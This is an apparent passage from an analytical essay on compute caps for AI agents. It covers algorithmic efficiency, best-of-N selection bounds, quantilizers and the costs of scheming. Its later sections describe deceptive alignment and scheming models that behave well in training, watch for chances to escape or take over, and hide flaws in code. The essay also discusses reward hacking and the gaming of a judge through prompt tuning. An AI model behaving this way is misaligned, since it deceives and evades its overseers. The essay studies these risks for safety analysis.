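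Raising the time limit from two hours to 24 let the old solvers solve only 14 more of the test problems, while better algorithms added about ten times as many. An operator who caps a solver's running time at two hours therefore loses very little of what it could do in a day, but learns almost nothing about what a later solver will do in two hours.

### Effective compute

For language models, researchers often combine both causes in one number:

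> effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations.

Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which is set to 1 in some starting year. If developers later need only a tenth as many operations to train an equally capable model, efficiency has risen to 10, and a training run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 10^26. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares GPT-2 and GPT-4 this way. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as many operations, and better algorithms increased efficiency by a factor of perhaps 5 to 50. Effective compute therefore grew by a factor of very roughly 10^5 to 10^6.

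The simplest way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of performance and track how the computation needed to reach it falls. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is about 3 times a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

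Predicting text well isn't what most people want from a model, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test results instead, and got about 6 times a year. They worked as follows:

1. They put models and benchmarks on one scale. On a benchmark of difficulty D, a model of capability C should score σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steep it is. A model scores 50% when C equals D. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.
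2. They assumed that C = k × ln F + b, where F is the number of training operations and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. The average was 0.168.
3. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from extra computation alone, a developer would have to multiply F by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

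At that pace, a developer who never increased training compute would get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in about three and a half years.

The weak point is k, which varies with the model family used to estimate it. Using Meta's Llama 2 models gives progress of 4 times a year, while using its Llama 3.1 models gives 20. Extra computation raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to algorithms. Ho and colleagues don't know why that family differs, and had no strong reason to leave it out. Across the three families they studied, the estimates run from 1 to 50 times a year, where 1 would mean no progress.

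### Why the estimates differ

Estimates differ partly because they count different things. After pretraining, developers also improve a model with further training, better data and better ways to use it. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates that try to count every kind of improvement, one of 3.5-fold a year and a newer one of 10-fold.

The estimated rate also depends on whose progress we measure. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The high end comes from MIRI's Aaron Scher, who in December 2025 put "catch-up" progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Developers who follow can copy published methods and train on text from the leading model, so they need far less computation than the leader did. Ho and colleagues left out distilled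 models for this reason. Catch-up progress is the relevant rate for an operator who wants a cap to keep today's best capabilities out of reach.

The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach and co-authors found gains of about 1.5 times a year for small pretraining runs and 2.5 times a year for the largest. Sorting a list shows how this can happen. A simple method takes about n² steps to sort n items, and a better one takes about n log₂ n. The better method is 4 times faster for 16 items and about 50,000 times faster for a million, so testing only on short lists would badly underestimate the improvement on long ones.

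Step 2 of Ho and colleagues' method assumes the same k for every model, so an improvement in b saves the same proportion of operations at every size. They say they don't have enough data to test this assumption, and they consider it the most important limitation of their estimate. If gains are larger at the frontier, a low cap stays restrictive for longer than the usual figures imply. A single number for efficiency is then also misleading, because it holds only for training runs of a certain size.

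### What a falling cap looks like

If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a cap that is meant to hold capability constant has to shrink by the same factor:

> cap after t years = original cap / g^t.

The following table starts from a training cap of 10^25 operations. The last column gives how long one H100 at 50% utilisation would take to use up the new cap.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of an unchanged cap after five years | Cap needed after five years | Time on one H100 |
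|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (small pretraining runs) | 7.6 times the original | 1.3 × 10^24 | 84 years |
| 2.5 (large pretraining runs) | 98 times | 1.0 × 10^23 | 6.6 years |
| 3 (the 2024 estimate) | 243 times | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.6 years |
| 6 (Ho and colleagues) | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10^21 | 30 days |
| 10 (the newer estimate for everything) | 100,000 times | 10^20 | 2.3 days |
| 60 (top of the catch-up range) | about 780 million times | 1.3 × 10^16 | 26 seconds |

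If the same amount of computation achieves 6 times as much each year, the cap has to fall below the 1.9 × 10^21 operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Governments can count large data centres, but they can't easily find every chip. Barnett argues that limits on computation would probably stop working if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

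Governments could write a falling cap into law in advance, but the effect of an error in g compounds each year. If they assume g is 3 times a year and it is actually 6, the cap will be 32 times too high after five years. The opposite mistake would make it 32 times too low and ban a lot of harmless work. Frequent reviews would help, although at 3 times a year, the computation allowed under an unchanged cap can achieve twice as much after about seven and a half months. This is probably why MIRI's draft agreement would ban research into better algorithms.

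All of this assumes that a trend will continue, which no theorem guarantees. For some problems, we know it can't. The odds of finding a random key with a given number of black-box guesses will be the same in five years, and a program that reliably checks a list for a 0 will still have to look at every digit in the worst case. A cap on computation stays equally restrictive wherever the best program already matches a proven lower bound, but we are nowhere near having such a bound for training a language model.

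### The price of an answer

Training costs can fall while the cost of running a model stays the same, so a cap on run-time operations has to be judged by figures for running models. Prices are the easiest to find. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for a model that scored 64.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. By early 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 73, cost about $0.04 per million tokens to run. That is a 500-fold drop in under three years, or very roughly tenfold a year. In 2025, Gundlach and co-authors estimated that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

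Prices also fall because chips get cheaper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a dollar spent on new AI chips buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year. Dividing by 1.35 to remove this effect reduces a yearly price fall of 5 to 10 times to one of 3.7 to 7.4 times. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 13 to 19% of the fall. Competition and thinner profit margins explain some of the rest, and neither reduces the amount of computation needed.

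By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each token, the newer model, with 8 billion parameters, needs about 22 times fewer operations per token than the older one, with 175 billion. A customer's budget in dollars went 500 times further, while a budget in operations went only 22 times further, assuming both models write answers of similar length. Some of that 22-fold gain came from training the smaller model on far more text, which uses more computation in training to reduce the computation needed at run time. An operator who caps only run-time operations still faces the full 22-fold gain.

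Developers also get more out of models they have already trained by giving them better prompts and tools or by choosing among several answers. Anthropic informally estimates that these improvements are equivalent to multiplying training compute by another factor of 3 each year. Many of these improvements use extra operations at run time, so a tight run-time cap would limit some of the benefit.

### More computation for the wrong plan

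Extra operations at run time don't always help. In *What Is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose task was to improve a small language model by training it further. Each agent had ten hours on one H100. In 1,338 attempts, the agents fixed errors, adjusted settings and usually produced a better model, but they rarely changed their basic approach. Of the 3,557 times an agent finished one training run and started another, only 74 (2.1%) involved a new strategy, such as a different training method or source of data.

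The first choice of training method depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code mostly adjusted all the model's weights, while Codex CLI mostly adjusted a small part of them, on every benchmark and with every starting model. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, the trained models still scored close to zero, but even there no agent switched strategy more than 10.6% of the time.

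Lim and colleagues then gave one agent a journal of its experiments, a library of advice and a second agent to diagnose its results. With this help it used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens. On school maths problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 percentage points. On AIME 2025, even the best attempt used about 14 million extra tokens to solve one more problem, which could have been luck. The agent followed all 22 of its adviser's suggestions for refining its current approach and none of the 21 for changing it.

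When a person stepped in halfway and told the agent in one sentence to switch from the wrong plan it had been refining, the result beat the agent's own continuation on all three benchmarks, by up to 17.4 points. Both versions started from the same saved model and had the same time left.

The agent with more tokens also had the journal and the adviser, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of run-time compute. The detailed experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, and Lim and colleagues left out newer models because they gave erratic results or had been trained on the test questions. A later agent that reconsiders its plans without being told to could achieve much more with the same budget, and an operator who had measured only the earlier agent would then have set the cap too high.

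### Would caps slow the search for better algorithms?

Researchers need computation to test new ideas, so a cap that applies to them might also slow the growth in efficiency. A cap on one deployed agent wouldn't, because better methods would still come from elsewhere. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

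Many of the 36 improvements took little computation to develop. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. The agent's budget of 10^25 operations would be enough to run them 250,000 times. Nine of the improvements took almost no operations, often because they reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so checking them doesn't require training a whole model. Some of those nine still need many chips at once. For example, one method for spreading training over many chips needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

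Barnett then asked how many of the improvements would have been possible under a cap on computation. Researchers could still have made about half of them if they had never had more operations than it took to train GPT-2, or if they had been limited to eight H100s.

These figures could be too low because they leave out failed experiments, earlier work that each idea built on, and later tests on larger models. They could also be too high, since researchers with less computation would waste less of it and might look for ideas that need less computation to test. The study also covers only published methods, while the largest companies keep many of theirs secret.

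Among algorithmic improvements that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s, and a cap at that level would hinder a good deal of research. Barnett still concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

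AI systems now do some of this research themselves, which might speed it up even if the amount of computation stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues worked out that if a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI systems enough better at research to raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%, efficiency grows faster and faster without any more people or chips. If the rate rises by less than 1%, growth slows down unless someone adds more of either.

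They roughly calculate that this would happen once each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They put the current figure at about 9% and think it is rising, although they call the uncertainty vast. They also point out that algorithmic progress has always come alongside growth in computation, so nobody has seen what happens to it under a worldwide cap.

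### How much room is left?

Some kinds of improvement soon reach a limit. If a program already runs at 50% of a chip's peak speed, better programming can at most double its speed. If training consists of two stages that take equally long, even eliminating one of them only halves the total time.

The best-known estimate for the whole of training starts from the human brain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people do. The argument has three steps:

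1. A person learns everything they know by adulthood with about 10^24 operations.
2. A future model, which the paper calls GPT-6, takes about 10^29 operations to train. (This was a projection from early 2025, not a measurement of the model that OpenAI later released under that name.)
3. If that model is about as capable as a person, better algorithms could in principle do the same job with 100,000 times fewer operations.

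If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, they would improve by that much in ten and a half years. If they became 6 times as efficient each year, it would take about six and a half.

Each step could be off by a lot. If the brain performs 10^13 operations per second instead of 10^15, a human upbringing takes about 10^22 operations, and the room for improvement grows to a factor of ten million. If the brain performs 10^17, an upbringing takes about 10^26 operations, and the factor shrinks to a thousand. If a model trained with 10^26 operations were already as capable as a person, the central estimate would drop from 100,000 to 100. The first step also leaves out evolution's contribution.

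The brain isn't an upper limit on efficiency either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the best possible algorithms are probably far more efficient. One reason is that a brain can't reuse the same connection in many places, the way a neural network can reuse a weight. Another is that people may get too little data for the size of their brains. By the rules that work best for language models, a brain should learn from about 10,000 times more data than it gets in a lifetime. Those rules may not apply to brains, so this is more of a guess than the comparison with human learning. No known lower bound rules out further progress at either level.

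## Can a cap limit harmful choices or hidden planning?

Efficiency determines how much an agent can achieve under a cap. An operator also wants to know what the agent will choose to do, and for one kind of agent, a limit on search does limit harmful choices. Suppose the agent draws N plans from a fixed distribution, such as a language model's answers to one prompt, and each plan has a probability ε of being harmful. The agent then picks one of the N by any rule at all. The chance that it picks a harmful plan is at most Nε:

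> P(the pick is harmful) ≤ P(at least one of the N plans is harmful)
>
> ≤ ε + ε + … + ε = Nε.

The first line holds because the agent can pick only a plan it has drawn. The second holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their chances. The same argument bounds the chance of guessing a key by black-box search. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses among the N plans, so the bound holds even if the agent spends any amount of computation on the choice or prefers harmful plans.

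If an agent chooses among N = 1,000 drawn plans, and each draw has a probability ε = 10^-6 of being harmful, the chance that it picks a harmful plan is at most Nε, or one in 1,000. If ε is 10^-3, Nε is 1, so the bound rules nothing out. If the draws are also independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 plans is harmful. An agent that prefers harmful plans will therefore pick one 63% of the time, compared with one time in 1,000 for an agent that picks at random.

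An agent can prefer harmful plans without anyone intending it. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies programs that draw N answers from a language model, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the one with the highest score from a reward model, a network trained to judge quality. Suppose a share ε of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above every safe answer. The program then returns an unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.01, that is 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model are both accurate on average, because they only have to misjudge 1% of the answers.

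A cap on operations limits N, the number of plans, because writing each plan takes computation. A plan of 1,000 tokens takes the agent's model about 2 × 10^14 operations, so a cap of 10^25 operations allows 5 × 10^10 plans. To keep the chance of harm below one in 1,000, ε, the chance that any one plan is harmful, would have to be below 2 × 10^-14. Testing can't confirm this, because to be 95% sure, testers would have to examine 1.5 × 10^14 plans without finding a harmful one. Even confirming that ε is below 10^-6 would take about 3 million plans. An operator who wants N to be 1,000 should limit the number of plans directly, because the equivalent cap of 2 × 10^17 operations would allow more plans if a smaller model could write them.

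### How far selection moves an agent

Drawing N outputs and returning the one with the highest reward is called best-of-N selection. Researchers often measure how much it changes a model's behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, and average this over the outputs that the selection returns. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that for best-of-N selection

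> divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N,

where log is the natural logarithm. They assume that the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, that there are finitely many possible outputs, and that no two outputs have the same reward.

The formula comes from ranking all outputs by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a single draw is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of N draws has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of N draws, that average is −1/N.

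That calculation treats the ranks as continuous, and with few possible outputs the true divergence can be much smaller. Suppose the model's only outputs are heads and tails, equally likely, and heads has the higher reward. As N grows, best-of-N selection returns heads almost every time, but the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Beirami and colleagues show that earlier papers were wrong to treat the formula as exact. It is nearly exact when each output is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the N samples.

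The bound on the divergence is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and only 23.6 for N = 5 × 10^10, but even a small divergence allows a lot of harm. If one plan in a million is harmful under the original distribution, an agent with a divergence of 5.9 could still choose harmful plans about 48% of the time. For best-of-1,000 selection, the simpler bound Nε limits that rate to 0.1%. An operator worried about rare disasters therefore learns much more from the number of draws than from the divergence.

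Less selection can also give better results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true quality of the output can change as selection on an imperfect reward gets stronger: it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If quality rises and then falls, an operator can improve the agent's choices by limiting N to the value where quality peaks. If quality keeps rising, a limit only makes the choices worse. For example, a reward model that scores every answer exactly one point too high still ranks the answers correctly. More draws then never lower the expected quality, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

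### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed not to look for the best action. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes, it starts from a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each action. It ranks the actions by how useful they seem, then picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10%.

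An action within the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as it was, and an action below it becomes impossible. (One on the borderline gets whatever probability is left over.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. If every action has some hidden cost of zero or more, it follows that

> expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

A quantilizer's bound applies to every kind of harm, including kinds nobody has thought of. If one in a million human actions causes a disaster, at most one in 10,000 actions by a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will.

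Best-of-N selection makes any action at most N times as likely as it would be without selection, so best-of-100 has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer's action ranks higher on average, at the 99.5th percentile compared with the 99th for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better than the quantilizer.

The limit also covers an agent's attempts to get around it. An agent that only has to do well enough might build a second agent that looks for the best action, since that is an effective way to do well. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people rarely do it.

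Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games in which the agent's official score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated hopping robot got points for leaning forward, and the agent trained to maximise those points leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers based on recordings of human players beat the maximising agents in all three games. Compared with an agent that imitated the human players, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only game where Taylor's guarantee applied.

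The guarantee can fail when actions can do hidden good as well as hidden harm. Suppose half of a person's ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden harm and the other half do 100 units of hidden good. The person does no net harm on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might pick only from the harmful half. Carey proves that if there is no limit to how good or bad the hidden effects can be, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

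MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make an action ten times as likely at each decision, so over six decisions it can make a particular sequence a million times as likely. If the harm comes from the sequence rather than any one action, the guarantee gives little protection.

### What the bounds assume

All these bounds assume that the starting distribution is already safe enough. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good and capable person would do the task. The model might instead describe someone who only thinks of themselves as good. A small q also makes the quantilizer more likely to select the model's rare outputs, which could include plans of the kind a deceptive AI would write. An agent with q = 0.001 also has to write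 about 1,000 plans to find one in the top thousandth, and according to the post, this probably can't compete with spending the same computation on a larger model.

Staying close to the starting distribution doesn't remove any unsafe outputs it contains. Wachi and colleagues prove a limit on how often a program returns an unsafe answer when its choices stay within a fixed distance of the distribution of answers that pass a safety filter. The limit holds however many answers the program draws. If one in 10,000 of the answers that pass is unsafe and the distance is 1 on their scale, the program returns an unsafe answer at most about 1% of the time. Even if it stays as close as possible, by picking at random from the answers that pass, it returns an unsafe answer one time in 10,000.

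The draws also have to come from that distribution. The bound Nε doesn't require them to be independent, but each must have a probability of at most ε of being harmful. This condition fails when an agent builds a plan step by step and uses scores to choose each step. Suppose a harmful plan has 20 steps, and at each step the model is equally likely to choose the harmful option or a harmless one. A complete plan is then harmful about one time in a million, and with ten complete plans the chance of a harmful pick is at most one in 100,000. If the agent instead draws ten options for each step and keeps the one with the highest score, it uses about the same amount of computation. But if the scores favour the harmful options, it ends up with the harmful plan 98% of the time. Wachi and colleagues exclude tree search from their results because it isn't a set of independent draws.

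The last condition is that nothing else is optimising the agent. Wahi reports that an automatic change to one system's prompt raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80%. The new prompt used words that the judge rewarded, but the system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, stayed the same. Changing a few words in a prompt barely affects the number of operations per answer, but it changes the distribution, so any earlier estimate of ε no longer applies.

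Training can do the same on a larger scale. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate its own best-of-10 picks, and repeats this six times. If the imitation is perfect, the final model behaves like best-of-a-million selection from the original. If the highest-scoring plan originally had a one in a million chance of being drawn, the final model produces it 63% of the time. An agent that draws a single plan from this model has N = 1, but the operator would be badly wrong to use the original ε.

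A cap on operations doesn't guarantee any of these conditions. A program that always writes the same harmful plan needs very few operations, and for that program ε is 1. Under the cap, the agent can also search step by step, rewrite its own prompt, or use weights produced by any amount of selection. To rely on the bound, an operator has to control how the agent searches.

### A budget with no room for deception

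Some researchers have hoped that a tight limit on computation would leave an AI too little to deceive anyone. *Deceptive Alignment*, part of *Risks from Learned Optimization* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, describes how such deception could arise. Training might produce a network that pursues a goal, and that goal might differ from the one its developers intended. If the network understands what training rewards, and that training will change it if it scores badly, it may behave well to keep its own goal. Once training ends, it no longer has that reason to behave well.

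Whether training favours such a network may depend on whether it also favours short programs or fast ones, which Evan Hubinger compares in his 2019 post *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. If developers look for the shortest program that does a difficult task, they may well get a powerful optimiser with a simple goal, because a few lines of code can direct an enormous search. Most simple goals aren't the ones the developers want, and an optimiser with the wrong goal could still do well in training so that the developers choose it. If they look for the fastest program instead, a deceptive one is at a disadvantage because it has to spend time checking whether it is still in training, which an honest program doesn't need to do.

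A compute cap limits a program's running time and not its length, so it might seem to favour honest programs.

### The smallest circuit for a task

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned this hope into a mathematical question in *Open question*. He asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting what a person will do, can be a "daemon", meaning an optimiser that has other aims and predicts well only because doing so serves them.

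Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit for a task can't contain a daemon. A daemon has to reason about whether it should predict well. A smaller circuit could leave out that reasoning and have the answer "yes" built in, so the answer could never change.

He didn't have a proof, partly because nobody has precisely defined terms like "daemon". A proof is also difficult because the daemon's reasoning could be scrambled, as if by encryption, so that no efficient procedure could find the smaller circuit inside it. He thinks the question matters mostly as practice for harder ones, since nearly all realistic training methods strongly favour simple solutions.

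Hubinger's post argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive:

1. Some collections of tasks are so varied that the cheapest way to do them all is to learn each one. Each task might supply some labelled pictures and ask for the labels of new ones, for example. The smallest circuit for the collection then searches for a good model and runs it.
2. Suppose that on one of the tasks, this search finds a deceptive model.
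3. Combine the tasks into one large task that starts by choosing among them at random. The same circuit is the smallest one for the large task, and it sometimes runs the deceptive model.

The circuit as a whole is as small as possible, but the models it finds don't have to be, because the fastest search doesn't necessarily find the fastest model. Hubinger concludes that a penalty on computation might be part of a solution but can't be all of it.

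Readers of the post raised two good objections. One noticed that the proof doesn't use the meaning of "deceptive" and would work for any other property. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a collection of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for a single task, but it doesn't show that either ever happens. Another reader asked why the smallest circuit would learn anything when it could have good rules built in. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. The reader agreed about tables but still expected built-in rules of thumb to beat learning. The argument therefore depends on its first two steps, which are plausible but unproven.

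Even if Christiano is right, a cap helps an operator very little. His conjecture concerns the smallest circuit, and a cap excludes all larger ones only if it is set at exactly the minimum. If an honest program needs 10^20 operations for a task and the cap is 10^25, a deceptive program can spend the same amount on the task and have 99.999% of the budget left. Nobody knows the minimum for any task of practical interest, because the known lower bounds are far too weak.

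### What scheming costs

Carlsmith, whose estimates for the brain appeared earlier, also wrote a report called *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, in the report, is a model that does well in training so that it can gain power later. It has to do up to three kinds of thinking that an honest model can skip:

- It has to work out that doing well in training serves its long-term goal.
- It has to keep checking whether it could escape or take over yet, and whether an apparent opportunity is a trap.
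- It may also choose to undermine people from the start, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes, and then it has to avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith thinks the first is probably easy. The second could be hard if people monitor the model closely, and the third is harder still. He compares the second to planning a coup in a police state where the police keep staging fake opportunities. A schemer can save effort by waiting for an unmistakable chance, but by then it may have helped people make AI systems safe.

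Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If a schemer spends ten of those steps deciding to play along, scheming uses about 0.1% of the network's computation. A schemer's goal may be simpler to store than an honest one, but he estimates that this saves at most a millionth of the network's parameters. He therefore guesses that the extra computation counts against scheming more than the simpler goal counts in its favor. He calls the calculation hazy, and thinks larger influences, such as when the developers stop training, could easily outweigh both effects.

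The cost could also be well below 0.1%. A network could do the extra reasoning in parallel with its normal work, or a model with a memory could decide once and store the conclusion. Carlsmith points out that training might then keep the stored conclusion, "do well in training", and remove the goal that led to it. The checks for an opportunity are harder to store, because the situation keeps changing. (Today's models can also do a fair amount of reasoning within a single forward pass.)

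For the agent with 10^25 operations, 0.1% of the budget is 10^22 operations, enough for 5 × 10^10 tokens, or the length of about 350,000 novels. To leave no room for scheming, a cap would have to be within 0.1% of what the honest work requires, but the European Commission's guidelines accept errors of 30% in counting operations.

A cap on the finished agent also comes too late to change its goals, whereas the speed argument is about which models training produces. The agent may not have to plan much at run time either. A model that behaves well until it reads a certain phrase only has to recognise the phrase, regardless of who worked out what it should do next.

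Developers could apply the pressure during training. Carlsmith suggests giving models less time and computation, and making them plan in text that people can read. But such models would probably perform worse than their competitors. For this reason, *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of a later piece by Hubinger, rejects the strategy of favoring models that use less computation, though it accepts that deceptive models use more. Carlsmith adds that some of these measures come close to using less capable models, which would also help against scheming.

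### What each argument still needs

Before a cap on operations says anything about an agent's conduct, each argument needs premises that the cap doesn't provide:

| Argument | What an operator also has to know |
|---|---|
| Picking one of N plans | The chance of a harmful plan is far below 1/N, and every plan comes from the distribution with that chance |
| Small divergence after best-of-N | The draws are independent, and the change isn't concentrated on harmful plans |
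| Quantilizers | The agent really chooses this way, the base distribution is safe, hidden benefits are limited, and harm doesn't build up over many decisions |
| Smallest circuits | They never contain an optimiser with other aims, and the cap leaves no room for anything larger |
| Speed costs of scheming | The limit applied during training, honest work used up almost all of it, and the model couldn't do the extra reasoning in parallel or store the result |
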